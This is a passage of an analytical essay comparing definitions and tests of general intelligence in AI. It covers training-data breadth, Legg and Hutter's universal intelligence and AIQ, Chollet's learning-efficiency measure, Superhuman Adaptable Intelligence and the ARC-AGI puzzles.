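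SFT did more damage outside mathematics. Gemma got worse on all 14 other benchmarks and Qwen on 10. Some of these drops probably happened because the models didn't answer in the expected form. Both scored zero on a test that requires "yes" or "no", where guessing alone would get some answers right. SFT did better than reinforcement learning on some of Qwen's tests. It raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 14.3 to 63.0, compared with 33.1 for reinforcement learning, and Qwen's GPQA score was also higher with SFT. The worked answers came from a larger Qwen model, which may explain why they suited Qwen better than Gemma.

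Cheng and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. If a strategy often worked on the training problems, the model becomes more likely to use it on new problems that look similar. This helps when the strategy also works on the new problems, and hurts when it replaces one that would have worked. They compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts, but the original model might have used those strategies too if given more attempts.

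This would also explain why training can make a model more reliable but less versatile. With training, Qwen's success rate on single attempts at AIME 2024 problems rose from 16% to 33%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. Both figures rose on a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved.

The researchers trained another copy of Qwen for the same number of steps, with 5,000 programming problems added to the mathematics. It did better than the mathematics-only copy on 11 of the 14 other benchmarks, including 8 of the 11 benchmarks unrelated to programming. This is modest evidence that more varied training data helps. But the copy did worse than the untrained model on five benchmarks, including tool use and following instructions, so the broader training did not improve it generally.

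### Coverage or general skill

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that current reasoning models succeed only when the underlying model has enough knowledge of a domain and the domain provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Programming meets both conditions, because models are trained on a lot of code and tests can check their work. On this view, people must collect more knowledge and build another checker each time they extend AI to a new area. The foundation argues that human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge in the same way. That contrast seems too strong, since people also reason better about subjects they know.

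A model can also generate its own training data by writing tasks that resemble a test, solving them, and training on the reasoning behind the solutions that a checker accepts. The ARC Prize Foundation notes that this can produce millions of tasks, enough to cover most of the space between the known examples. A secret test drawn from the same space would then be a poor measure of generalisation, even if none of its items had leaked.

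The opposing view is that sufficiently varied tasks teach more general skills, such as exploring, testing guesses and remembering the results. XLand and AdA were attempts to produce such skills. Chen and colleagues call the ability to improve over a series of tasks a "meta-capability" and think models need explicit training for it. They leave open whether it extends from games to real work.

The image studies suggest that varied training reduces the amount of new data a model needs for each new kind of case, but does not eliminate the need for it. Ability cannot depend only on coverage, because training on four other styles of picture improved CLIP's accuracy on sketches, and practice with a search engine helped an agent to shop. But gains in new environments averaged 3.4 points, and were smaller and less consistent than we would expect if varied practice reliably produced general skill.

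The disagreement is partly about scale. Xi and colleagues trained agents in one or a few environments, and someone who believes in variety can reply that thousands are needed. To test this, researchers would have to add environments while keeping the total amount of training fixed, and measure performance in environments unlike any used in training. If performance there kept rising, the case for general skill would be much stronger. If it rose only in environments that resembled the added ones, the coverage view would explain the results better.

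Whether broader training data gives broader ability matters most when nobody can list the tasks in advance, or when there is no ready way to check results. A scientist working on a new problem, for example, may have neither earlier examples to learn from nor a quick way to tell whether an idea is right.

### What a dataset specification would have to state

Suppose a company orders training data for an assistant meant to do any kind of office work. A request for "a large and diverse dataset" would be too vague, because two suppliers could meet it with data that produced very different assistants.

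The specification would need to state which features vary and which stay constant. In CoinRun, thousands of levels differed in their obstacles but always had the coin at the end. In an office dataset, every task might come with a list of available commands, and the assistant might then be unable to work without one, like the agents trained on BabyAI. The specification would also need to state which features occur together. If all the complaints in the data are emails and all the orders are forms, the assistant can learn to recognise a complaint by its format.

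Difficulty has to be stated relative to a particular learner. Xi and colleagues sorted tasks into easy and hard by how often one 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in eight attempts. In four of the five environments, that model scored higher overall after training on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. A stronger model might find all of the tasks easy and learn little from them. A useful specification would therefore give a named model's success rate, its tools and its number of attempts, and provide for new tasks as the model improves.

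Novelty is harder to define. When the ARC Prize Foundation designed a set of games, it used program length to test whether they were different enough. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. For instance, if each game has a 100-line solution, a 90-line program that solves both would mean they share most of their logic. This test prevents a designer from counting a recoloured game as new. But it requires a working solution to each task, so it cannot be applied to tasks such as handling a difficult customer, for which nobody can write a short program.

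In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied agents that write instructions for themselves while practising and reuse them later. Of 21 sets of instructions that improved performance on the practice tasks, 5 kept the whole gain on held-out tasks, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. One agent had an instruction to create a summary file when required, and changed it to require one every time. Its practice score rose by 5 points and its test score fell by 5.

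Every test in that study used the same type of task as the practice, but some differed from it more than others. The held-out tasks were new spreadsheets in one benchmark, new code repositories in another and new medical specialties in a third. For the office assistant, the company could hold back some invoices, all the invoices from one supplier, or all work involving invoices. Only the last would test whether the assistant can learn a type of work that was missing from its training. Even then, the company would have to check the pretraining data as well as its own, because pretraining on web text has probably already exposed the model to invoices.

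## General intelligence as average success over all environments

A definition of general intelligence can't start from one kind of task, such as office work. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) therefore includes every task that a computer program could generate and gives each one a weight. Legg and Hutter collected about 70 definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed the common elements into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then gave each part a mathematical meaning.

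### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter use reinforcement learning, where the agent receives an observation with each reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning both coins if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one, but if the coins are biased, a good agent learns this from the results and changes its guess.

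An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1, so success lies between 0 and 1. Their "wide range of environments" includes every such environment that a computer program could simulate, even random ones like the coin game.

There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter set the weights by Kolmogorov complexity, which here means the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The coin game needs only a short program, while a realistic city would need a very long one. Each extra bit halves the weight. The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is:

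Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

where K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it.

### What the weights reward

An environment of 5 bits has a weight of 1/32, and one of 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576, so the simpler one counts 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as much. Raising an agent's reward from 0.50 to 0.51 in the simpler environment adds about as much to its score as raising its reward from 0 to 1 in 328 of the complex ones.

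There are many more long programs than short ones, which partly makes up for their low weights. But the weights sum to at most 1, so the total weight of environments above a given complexity shrinks towards zero as that complexity rises. A finite list of environments therefore carries 99% of the weight, or any other share below 100%. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) estimates that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95%. This rough figure assumes a programming language in which one to four bits are enough to describe an environment.

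Legg and Hutter present the low weight of complex environments as an advantage because it gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays chess extremely well and does nothing else. If the shortest program for chess takes 1,000 bits, perfect play adds at most about 10⁻³⁰¹ to the score. A very simple learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit basic patterns in many environments. A learner that also remembers the previous step scores higher still, because it can succeed in environments that reward alternating between two actions. Looking ahead also helps. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, an agent gets a small reward each time it rests at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down.

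AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter don't know how high people would score, but suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

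The justification for giving simple environments more weight is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but gives 58 for k = 5. If simple environments have more weight, agents that prefer simple explanations will score higher on average.

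*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. We can prefer simple explanations of the world we are in without valuing success in simple worlds more than success in complex ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe compare an agent that solves everything of complexity below 20 bits and nothing above with one that does reasonably well everywhere, and doubt that the first is more intelligent.

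One way to change the weights, proposed by Bill Hibbard, is to leave out environments below some minimum complexity, but somebody would have to choose the minimum, and the measure would no longer suit weak agents. Chris Wallace described another, in which the weights fall much more slowly as complexity rises.

Neither change would make complexity a measure of difficulty. An environment can have very complicated observations and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Another environment may have a complicated part that the agent can reach only through one particular sequence of actions. If that sequence is 20 choices between two actions, an agent that acts at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, and will probably encounter only the simple part.

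### Can anyone calculate the score?

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although they can check for only some patterns. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

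This is a good defence of the definition, but a practical test still needs a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. One candidate is *Levin's Kt complexity*, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With base-2 logarithms, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps counts as 30 bits. A 15-bit program that runs for about a million steps counts as about 35 bits, so the shorter program is more complex by this measure.

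Researchers also use the score as a purely theoretical scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to describe artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as regions on a continuum that ends with AIXI, and argues that this reduces the need for exact thresholds. But we can't use the scale to determine where an actual system belongs.

### Dependence on the programming language

The length of a program depends on the programming language or, in the formal definition, on the *reference machine* that runs it. An environment that takes 5 bits to describe on one machine might take 50 on another. Legg and Hutter point out that any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes any environment's complexity by at most that length. They expect the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly capable agents, but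 acknowledge that it can change how agents compare.

A fixed number of bits can still make a large difference to an environment's weight, because the number appears in an exponent. A 100-bit translation program could change the weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can reverse the ranking completely. One of their proofs goes as follows, with 1% as an example:

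1. Take an AIXI designed for some ordinary reference machine, and note its first action.
2. Construct an environment in which that action leads to no reward for ever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever.
3. Choose weights that give this environment 99% of the total and divide the remaining 1% among all environments as before.

AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The new weights still include every computable environment. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine puts its score as close to the maximum as we like. They do this by giving most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows its usual policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates.

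Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural choices, but they know of no accepted criterion for a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one from how easily machines simulate each other, but the probabilities he was looking for do not exist. Another suggestion is to allow only machines with a short translation to and from a standard machine, but somebody must still choose the standard. The formula is therefore incomplete until its user specifies a machine. Legg and Hutter answer the no-free-lunch theorem by saying that they do not weight all environments equally. This answer has the same limitation, because it works only if the chosen weights suit the world we care about.

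### Reward as the only goal

Legg and Hutter use reward because it can convey a goal to an agent that doesn't understand language, much as trainers use food with animals. Almost any problem can be expressed through rewards, including winning at chess or writing a novel. However, a low score can mean either that the agent couldn't do the task or that it hadn't worked out what the task was.

Legg and Hutter also concede that it is odd to make reward part of the environment, since nothing in the universe itself defines a reward for a particular agent. But if agents controlled their own reward, the perfect agent could simply give itself the maximum. They say a separate goal system, which observes the environment and issues the reward, would be more accurate.

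The limit on total reward can also penalise agents that learn slowly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe a robot that must press the button matching the position of a ball. The possible rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that they never add up to more than 1. A robot that always presses the same button scores 1/3 on average. One that needs ten rounds to discover the rule, and earns nothing until then, has by then lost 99.9% of the possible reward. Other environments in the sum give rewards later, but any environment that keeps giving rewards must eventually have little left to give.

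A single total also requires success in one environment to be comparable with success in another. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies this as an assumption built into the weights. Someone who thinks conversation and maze-solving skills can't be measured on a common scale will reject the total, whichever reference machine is used.

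### The cost of learning and computing

The formula ignores how much computing power an agent uses. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could come arbitrarily close to the maximum score by memorising what AIXI would do for enough steps. Legg and Hutter consider a machine intelligent if it succeeds in a huge range of environments, even if it does so using a gigantic table of stored answers. They argue that we do not normally judge intelligence by resources, since a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

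Pei Wang takes the opposite view, defining intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources" (quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, 2026). On that definition, a machine with an answer stored for every situation would not count as intelligent, because it never has to adapt. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) keeps the weighted sum but replaces the infinite set of environments with a finite list of tasks to relate performance to energy use. This makes the score calculable but brings back the problem of choosing the tasks.

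Universal intelligence partly reflects how quickly an agent learns, since a slow learner misses rewards. But it does not adjust for knowledge that developers built in beforehand or for practice before the test. Chollet's alternative definition accounts for both.

### Sampling programs: the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

The earliest practical test related to universal intelligence is the *C-test* of 1998, in which people or machines continue sequences of letters. Each sequence has a calculated Kt complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. People's scores correlated highly with their results on an ordinary IQ test. But the test involves only prediction, so an agent never has to explore or plan. High scores on such puzzles are also weak evidence of general ability in a machine. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) notes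 that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored much like people on classic IQ tests. The format is still in use, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) presents a C-test that uses language models as its reference.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* (AIQ), a test with interactive environments. They avoided calculating complexity by generating the environment programs at random. If a computer produces a program bit by bit with coin tosses, a particular 20-bit program has probability 2⁻²⁰ of being generated, so the sampling already weights programs by length. The agent's score is its average reward over the sampled programs.

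Legg and Veness adapted BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine. Each program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computing steps in a round, never read an action, or never wrote any output. They ran each remaining program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

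In the main experiment, the researchers tested most of the agents on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents ranked as expected. The agent that acted at random scored lowest, followed by one that only tracked the average reward of each action, then three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, scored highest. It learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials, but more computing for planning consistently raised its score.

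Trivial environments dominated the sample less than one might expect from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's estimate. Almost 40% of the usable programs had 10 symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more. Programs with fewer than five symbols produced nothing very interesting, while many programs with about 30 seemed incomprehensible to the researchers.

The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the order of reward and observation. This is some evidence against the worry about reference machines, but all the variants were versions of BF. The agents were also few and simple, and their expected order was clear. The experiment therefore shows that the test can detect large differences between basic learners, but not whether it would rank more capable systems sensibly.

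### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test for people and animals as well as machines, so it couldn't require 100,000 rounds. Their *anytime test* adapts to the level of whoever takes it. The examiner can stop at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. Their 2010 paper presents the design and example environments, including mazes and board games, but has no ranking of agents like the one for AIQ.

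The designers sample only environments in which the agent always has at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. This rules out environments that give the same reward whatever the agent does, and also the permanent heavens and hells in Leike and Hutter's proofs. An agent may still make a mistake that it can't undo, provided that its later actions affect its reward. Many ordinary games fail the requirement, because a draughts player can reach a position in which every move loses. The designers suggest awarding points for holding out longer in such games.

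The test also limits the number of rounds and uses a version of Kt complexity based on the environment's slowest response, both to keep the test short. This version counts an environment as complex if it can take hours to respond to one action, even if its program is very short.

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others tried a simpler test on people, using environments with three, six or nine states and random connections between them. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than basic Q-learning, and suspect that the environments' random patterns suited algorithms better than people. If so, a test can favour one kind of learner even when it avoids human culture and language. It's also possible that people are no better than a simple algorithm in environments where they can't use anything they already know.

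### The definition as a specification

Universal intelligence specifies general intelligence more completely than a request for "a large and diverse dataset" does, because it gives every computable task an explicit weight once its user has chosen a reference machine. Developers can also draw practice and test environments independently from one distribution, as Legg and Veness did for their tests. This guarantees the same-source assumption and makes the test score an unbiased estimate of average success over that distribution.

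However, the estimate applies only to the distribution of environments the machine produces. According to Legg and Veness, a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, would produce more environments with list-like structure, while one resembling Prolog, a language for logic, would produce more with logical rules. A more complex machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Ideally, they say, the machine would resemble the real world, so that each challenge would be as common in the test as in life. But such a machine would be much harder to build, and someone would need to know how common each challenge is in life, which is the same problem developers face when they try to collect representative data.

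The user must also decide how long each trial lasts, how much computing an agent may use and how much it may practise beforehand. Legg and Hutter suggested letting agents train on sampled environments before the test, which would make the agents' scores less dependent on the reference machine. But it would also let a developer raise an agent's score just by giving it more practice, as happened in CoinRun with unlimited generated levels.

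## General intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills

Chollet defines intelligence as the skill a system gains relative to the information it uses, counting both its practice and the knowledge its developers built in.

### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can make a system skilled at a known task by giving it built-in knowledge or training data. His extreme example of relying on data is a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and takes the action stored with it. The program generalises a little, because the match doesn't have to be exact, but adding more situations never makes it better at generalising. Still, a developer who can generate unlimited data for a video game could make such a program play it extremely well.

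Legg and Hutter would call a huge table of stored answers intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments, whereas Chollet would regard it as only a product of someone else's intelligence.

His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, though only in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably, even though a ranking by skill against top players would have put the program above them.

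A highly skilled program may be intelligent, but the argument shows that its skill is not enough to establish this. Chollet accepts that a system that learns from data may have some intelligence. To find out how much, we have to know what knowledge the system started with and what experience it was given.

### The terms of the definition

Chollet separates the *intelligent system*, which learns, from the *skill program* that it produces. If a neural network learns to play a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. His definition uses six further terms:

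- A *task* presents situations, such as positions in a game, and scores the responses.
- The *scope* is the set of tasks that the system can learn well enough and that the evaluator values.
- A *curriculum* is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training.
- *Priors* are the relevant information about a task that the system has before training.
- *Experience* is the relevant information that it receives in training and has not yet absorbed.
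- *Generalisation difficulty* is how far a good solution differs from the simplest program that fits the training situations.

The last three have a mathematical form based on Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and H(S) its complexity in bits. H(S | z) is the number of bits it takes to specify S for someone who already has z. If R is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, then:

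generalisation difficulty: GD = H(S | R, starting system) / H(S)

priors: P = (H(S) − H(S | starting system)) / H(S)

experience: E = Σ [H(S | current system) − H(S | current system, new data)] / H(S), summed over the training steps

Chollet describes generalisation difficulty in words as the fraction of the solution that R and the starting system explain, but his formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained. The rest of his definition requires the version in the formula.

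A small example shows why R can fail. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is labelled "no" and 0.15 is labelled "yes". One of the shortest rules that fits both is "yes if the number is above zero". If the next number is −0.1 and its label is "yes", that rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

Experience depends on the learner as well as the data. If a fast learner masters a 100-step curriculum in the first 10 steps, the other 90 add nothing to its experience because they contain no new information for it. All 100 steps count as experience for a slower learner that needs them to master the same curriculum.

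### The formula

Chollet combines these terms as follows:

intelligence = average, over the tasks in the scope, of ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)

Here θ is the skill level a task requires, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. The sum covers only the curricula C that bring the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of each curriculum. A system that learns the task only half the time therefore gets a lower score. A second version of the formula uses the highest skill the system can reach instead of a fixed requirement.

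Because the formula averages over the tasks in scope, a system that learned one task very efficiently could outscore one that learned a thousand fairly efficiently. Chollet therefore insists that systems be compared over the same scope.

A task adds nothing to a system's score if the simplest program that fits the training situations also works on the new ones, since GD is then zero. Chollet intends this, because he thinks such a task involves no real uncertainty. Oddly, though, a system that worked out Newton's law of gravity from a few observations would get no credit if the law was also the simplest rule that fitted them. Universal intelligence, by contrast, gives higher scores to agents that prefer simple explanations.

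### Two systems with equal skill

Suppose two systems learn to sort a company's invoices equally well, and the shortest program that does this takes 1,000 bits. System A starts with 100 bits of relevant information and receives 400 more from 40 examples. System B starts with 600 bits, because its engineers knew a lot about invoices, and receives 200 more from 20 examples. System A needs another 500 bits to get from the simplest rule that fits its examples to a good solution, and System B needs another 200. Both systems always succeed, and we set θ and ω to 1.

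| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill reached | 1 | 1 |
| Examples | 40 | 20 |
| Priors (P) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Experience (E) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| GD / (P + E) | 1.00 | 0.25 |

A and B would tie on a test of skill, and B would come out ahead if we compared only the number of examples used. Chollet's formula gives A four times B's score, although B used only 1.6 times as much information in total. B's built-in knowledge lowers its score by increasing P and, because it leaves less to work out, by reducing GD. If the engineers had written the whole solution into B, it would have scored zero.

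### What the mathematics can support

These figures are invented, and nobody could calculate them for a real system, because H is uncomputable. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function can even approximate H to within a fixed error.

He also shows that generalisation difficulty depends heavily on the programming language. Suppose the top of the fraction is 1 bit and the bottom is 100 in one language, giving a difficulty of 0.01. If every program needed an extra million bits in another language, the difficulty would be 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1. With the same change, the invoice systems would score about 2,001 and 1,250, so A would score 1.6 times as much as B instead of four times. With other starting figures, the order could reverse.

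Such a language is as unnatural as the machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs, and researchers could agree in advance on a sensible one instead. Gurevich accepts this in principle, but he thinks the mathematics is best taken as inspiration and that Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on it. The practical advice in Chollet's paper supports his view, since an evaluator can follow it without calculating any complexity.

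### Requirements for a test

For a fair comparison, Chollet recommends choosing systems with the same scope and similar priors, fixing a level of skill that all of them can reach, and measuring how much experience each one needs to get there. A benchmark for human-like general intelligence should also meet these requirements:

- Neither the system nor its developers know the test tasks in advance.
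- The benchmark's designers list all the prior knowledge it assumes, and this is no more than people are born with.
- The designers control how much experience a system can use. Developers cannot generate unlimited practice data, and a person's amount of practice is enough.
- The designers measure the generalisation difficulty, or at least describe what kind of generalisation the test requires.
- The results are reliable, so different researchers who test the same system reach the same conclusion.
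- The designers establish validity by measuring how well success on the test predicts success at real tasks.

Chollet built a puzzle test called ARC to meet as many of these requirements as he could. He also suggested a way to test agents with existing games. A developer would train an agent on one game, and an independent examiner would then give it several variants that the developer had never seen. The variants would have to differ enough that the best simple strategy for the original game fails on them, so new levels alone would not be enough. The agent's score would depend on how much experience it needed to reach a set level of skill in each variant. An agent trained on Dota 2, for example, could be tested on other games of the same genre, such as League of Legends.

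Validity is the hardest requirement to meet. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant asked in return what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a similar criticism, that a test built on this definition may only measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Defenders answer that the puzzles are deliberately varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them must lack something important. That is a reasonable interpretation of a failure, but a success is harder to interpret, because a system may pass by a method that is no use on other tasks. Only evidence about what the scores predict could settle whether such a test is valid, and Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he didn't yet have that evidence for ARC.

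### Pretrained models

The definition is hardest to apply to large language models. Chollet's formula counts whatever a system knows before it starts a task as priors, which for a language model includes everything relevant from its pretraining. Nobody can measure how much that is, and Chollet calls it generally impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He also says a system with more extensive priors than a test assumes should not take that test. Applied strictly, this would rule out most comparisons between people and models trained on much of the web.

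A test of learning efficiency arguably needs to account only for prior knowledge that is relevant to its tasks. Reading millions of recipes gives a model no advantage at a puzzle about coloured shapes, so a test can reduce the influence of prior knowledge by using tasks for which ordinary web text is little help. This works only until developers generate similar tasks and train models on them.

Researchers can also compare two training methods that start from the same pretrained model. The priors are then equal, even though nobody knows how large they are, so the method that reaches the required skill with less experience is more efficient. This experiment can't show how either model compares with a person.

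### Human-like priors and human tasks

Chollet wants tests to assume only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, the basic expectations that people seem to be born with. We expect objects to hold together and to keep existing when out of sight, and we expect some of them to be agents with goals. We also have a sense of small numbers and simple geometry. A learner that started with different expectations might do badly on such a test even if it were just as capable. Chollet admits the exact list is unsettled.

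*On the universal definition of intelligence* criticises Chollet's approach as somewhat anthropocentric. Chollet accepts the description and argues that a human frame of reference is necessary, because any ability is limited to some range of tasks. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but can't survive on Venus. Likewise, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they are worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest route.

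This is a strong defence, because Legg and Hutter's supposedly universal measure also depends on a choice of reference machine, which can determine which agent scores higher. Chollet's evaluator has to choose the tasks and their values, but at least anyone can see and dispute those choices. However, we can infer little from a score about a system's ability outside the chosen tasks.

### What matters to a user

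A hospital that buys an X-ray reader wants correct diagnoses, and may not care how many images the developer used. *On the universal definition of intelligence* similarly objects that rewarding efficient learning could slow the development of the highly accurate models now in demand. Chollet answers that skill is the right measure when the task will stay as specified. The system's ability to learn matters when the hospital buys a new scanner or sees a new disease, and how much it matters depends on how often such changes happen and how much retraining costs.

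Chollet measures efficiency in terms of information, but he suggests that evaluators could also count computing power, time, energy or the risk involved in gaining experience. For example, a robot that rarely falls while learning may be worth more than one that needs few instructions.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* also points out that learning curves can cross. One student may learn quickly up to a score of 90% and then slow down, while another starts slowly but learns faster than the first beyond 90%. Chollet's formula deals with this by fixing the required skill level, but the first student may then rank higher at a threshold of 80% and the second at 99%. Evaluators should therefore report results for several thresholds.

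The same paper objects that children often learn better than adults, so the definition implies that intelligence declines with age. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because psychologists already distinguish the ability to solve new problems from accumulated knowledge and skill, and an adult can have less of the first and far more of the second. But it shows that Chollet's measure leaves out much of what people mean when they call an experienced adult intelligent. He offers his definition as a useful target for research and doesn't claim it is the only correct one.

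### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, propose a different target in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They define *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI) as a system's ability to adapt so that it outperforms humans at any task they can do, and to adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills.

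They reject the term "general intelligence" because they don't think people have it. In their view, evolution made us good at what mattered for survival, and we overlook what we're bad at because we can't perceive our own blind spots. They conclude that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers can now play much better than he does.

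Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The reply is partly fair, but the chess example is weaker. It shows only that computers play better than people, who can still learn the game. Carlsen's skill is also evidence that people can learn well beyond what evolution prepared them for. Chollet agrees that people are general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call that description a contradiction, so much of this dispute is about what "general" means.

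Goldfeder and colleagues also have a practical argument for specialised systems. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. AlphaFold became so accurate at predicting protein structures by specialising in that one problem, and they doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would match it. But the energy argument holds only if each task needs its own share. When tasks have something in common, learning one can help with another, as they acknowledge.

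Their proposal resembles Chollet's in rewarding learning over existing skill, but the two would often disagree about which system had succeeded.

| Case | Chollet's definition | SAI |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice systems A and B | A does better, because it used less information | B does better, if speed means the number of examples |
| A system learns human tasks as efficiently as people do, but never exceeds them | Success at the human level | Failure |
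| A program needs millions of games against itself to exceed people at one game | Low score, because it needed so much experience | Success at that game, and a better result the faster it learned |
| A system learns useful tasks that no person can do | Counts only if the evaluator includes those tasks | Required, in addition to exceeding people at human tasks |

The most important difference, shown in the first row, is that SAI's measure makes no deduction for prior knowledge, so a developer could improve a system's result by training it in advance on material close to the new tasks. Such training helps a customer who only wants the system to learn a job quickly. But a researcher who wants to know how well the system learns again faces the problem of skill that comes from prior training, because quick adaptation may only mean that the new task resembled the training material.

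Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence. Yet their definition requires a system to exceed humans at any task humans can do, so researchers would still have to measure human performance. The definition is also very broad for a proposal that recommends specialisation. The two are consistent only because a system may specialise in one task at a time, provided that it could have learned any of the others.

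A working test would need more detail than they give. "Speed" could mean hours, examples or computing power, and a system that learns from few examples may need a lot of computing power. They also leave "useful" undefined, saying others can choose between standards such as economic value and social agreement. Varlotta (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not General. It Never Was*, objects that replacing generality with usefulness only moves the problem. An evaluator would still have to decide which tasks count and how much each is worth, as Chollet's evaluator does when setting ω.

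## ARC-AGI: a test built to measure learning, and how systems came to pass it

Chollet published his definition of intelligence in 2019 together with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which researchers now call ARC-AGI-1. In 2024, he and Mike Knoop founded the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on the test and has released two more versions. All three versions consist of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge, but each was very hard for AI systems when it was released. Systems took about five years to reach high scores on the first version and six months on the third. They may have become better at learning, but developers may also have trained them on similar puzzles or given them better software for taking the test.

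### Puzzles with coloured grids

An ARC-AGI-1 task usually shows three to five pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. Solvers get two attempts.

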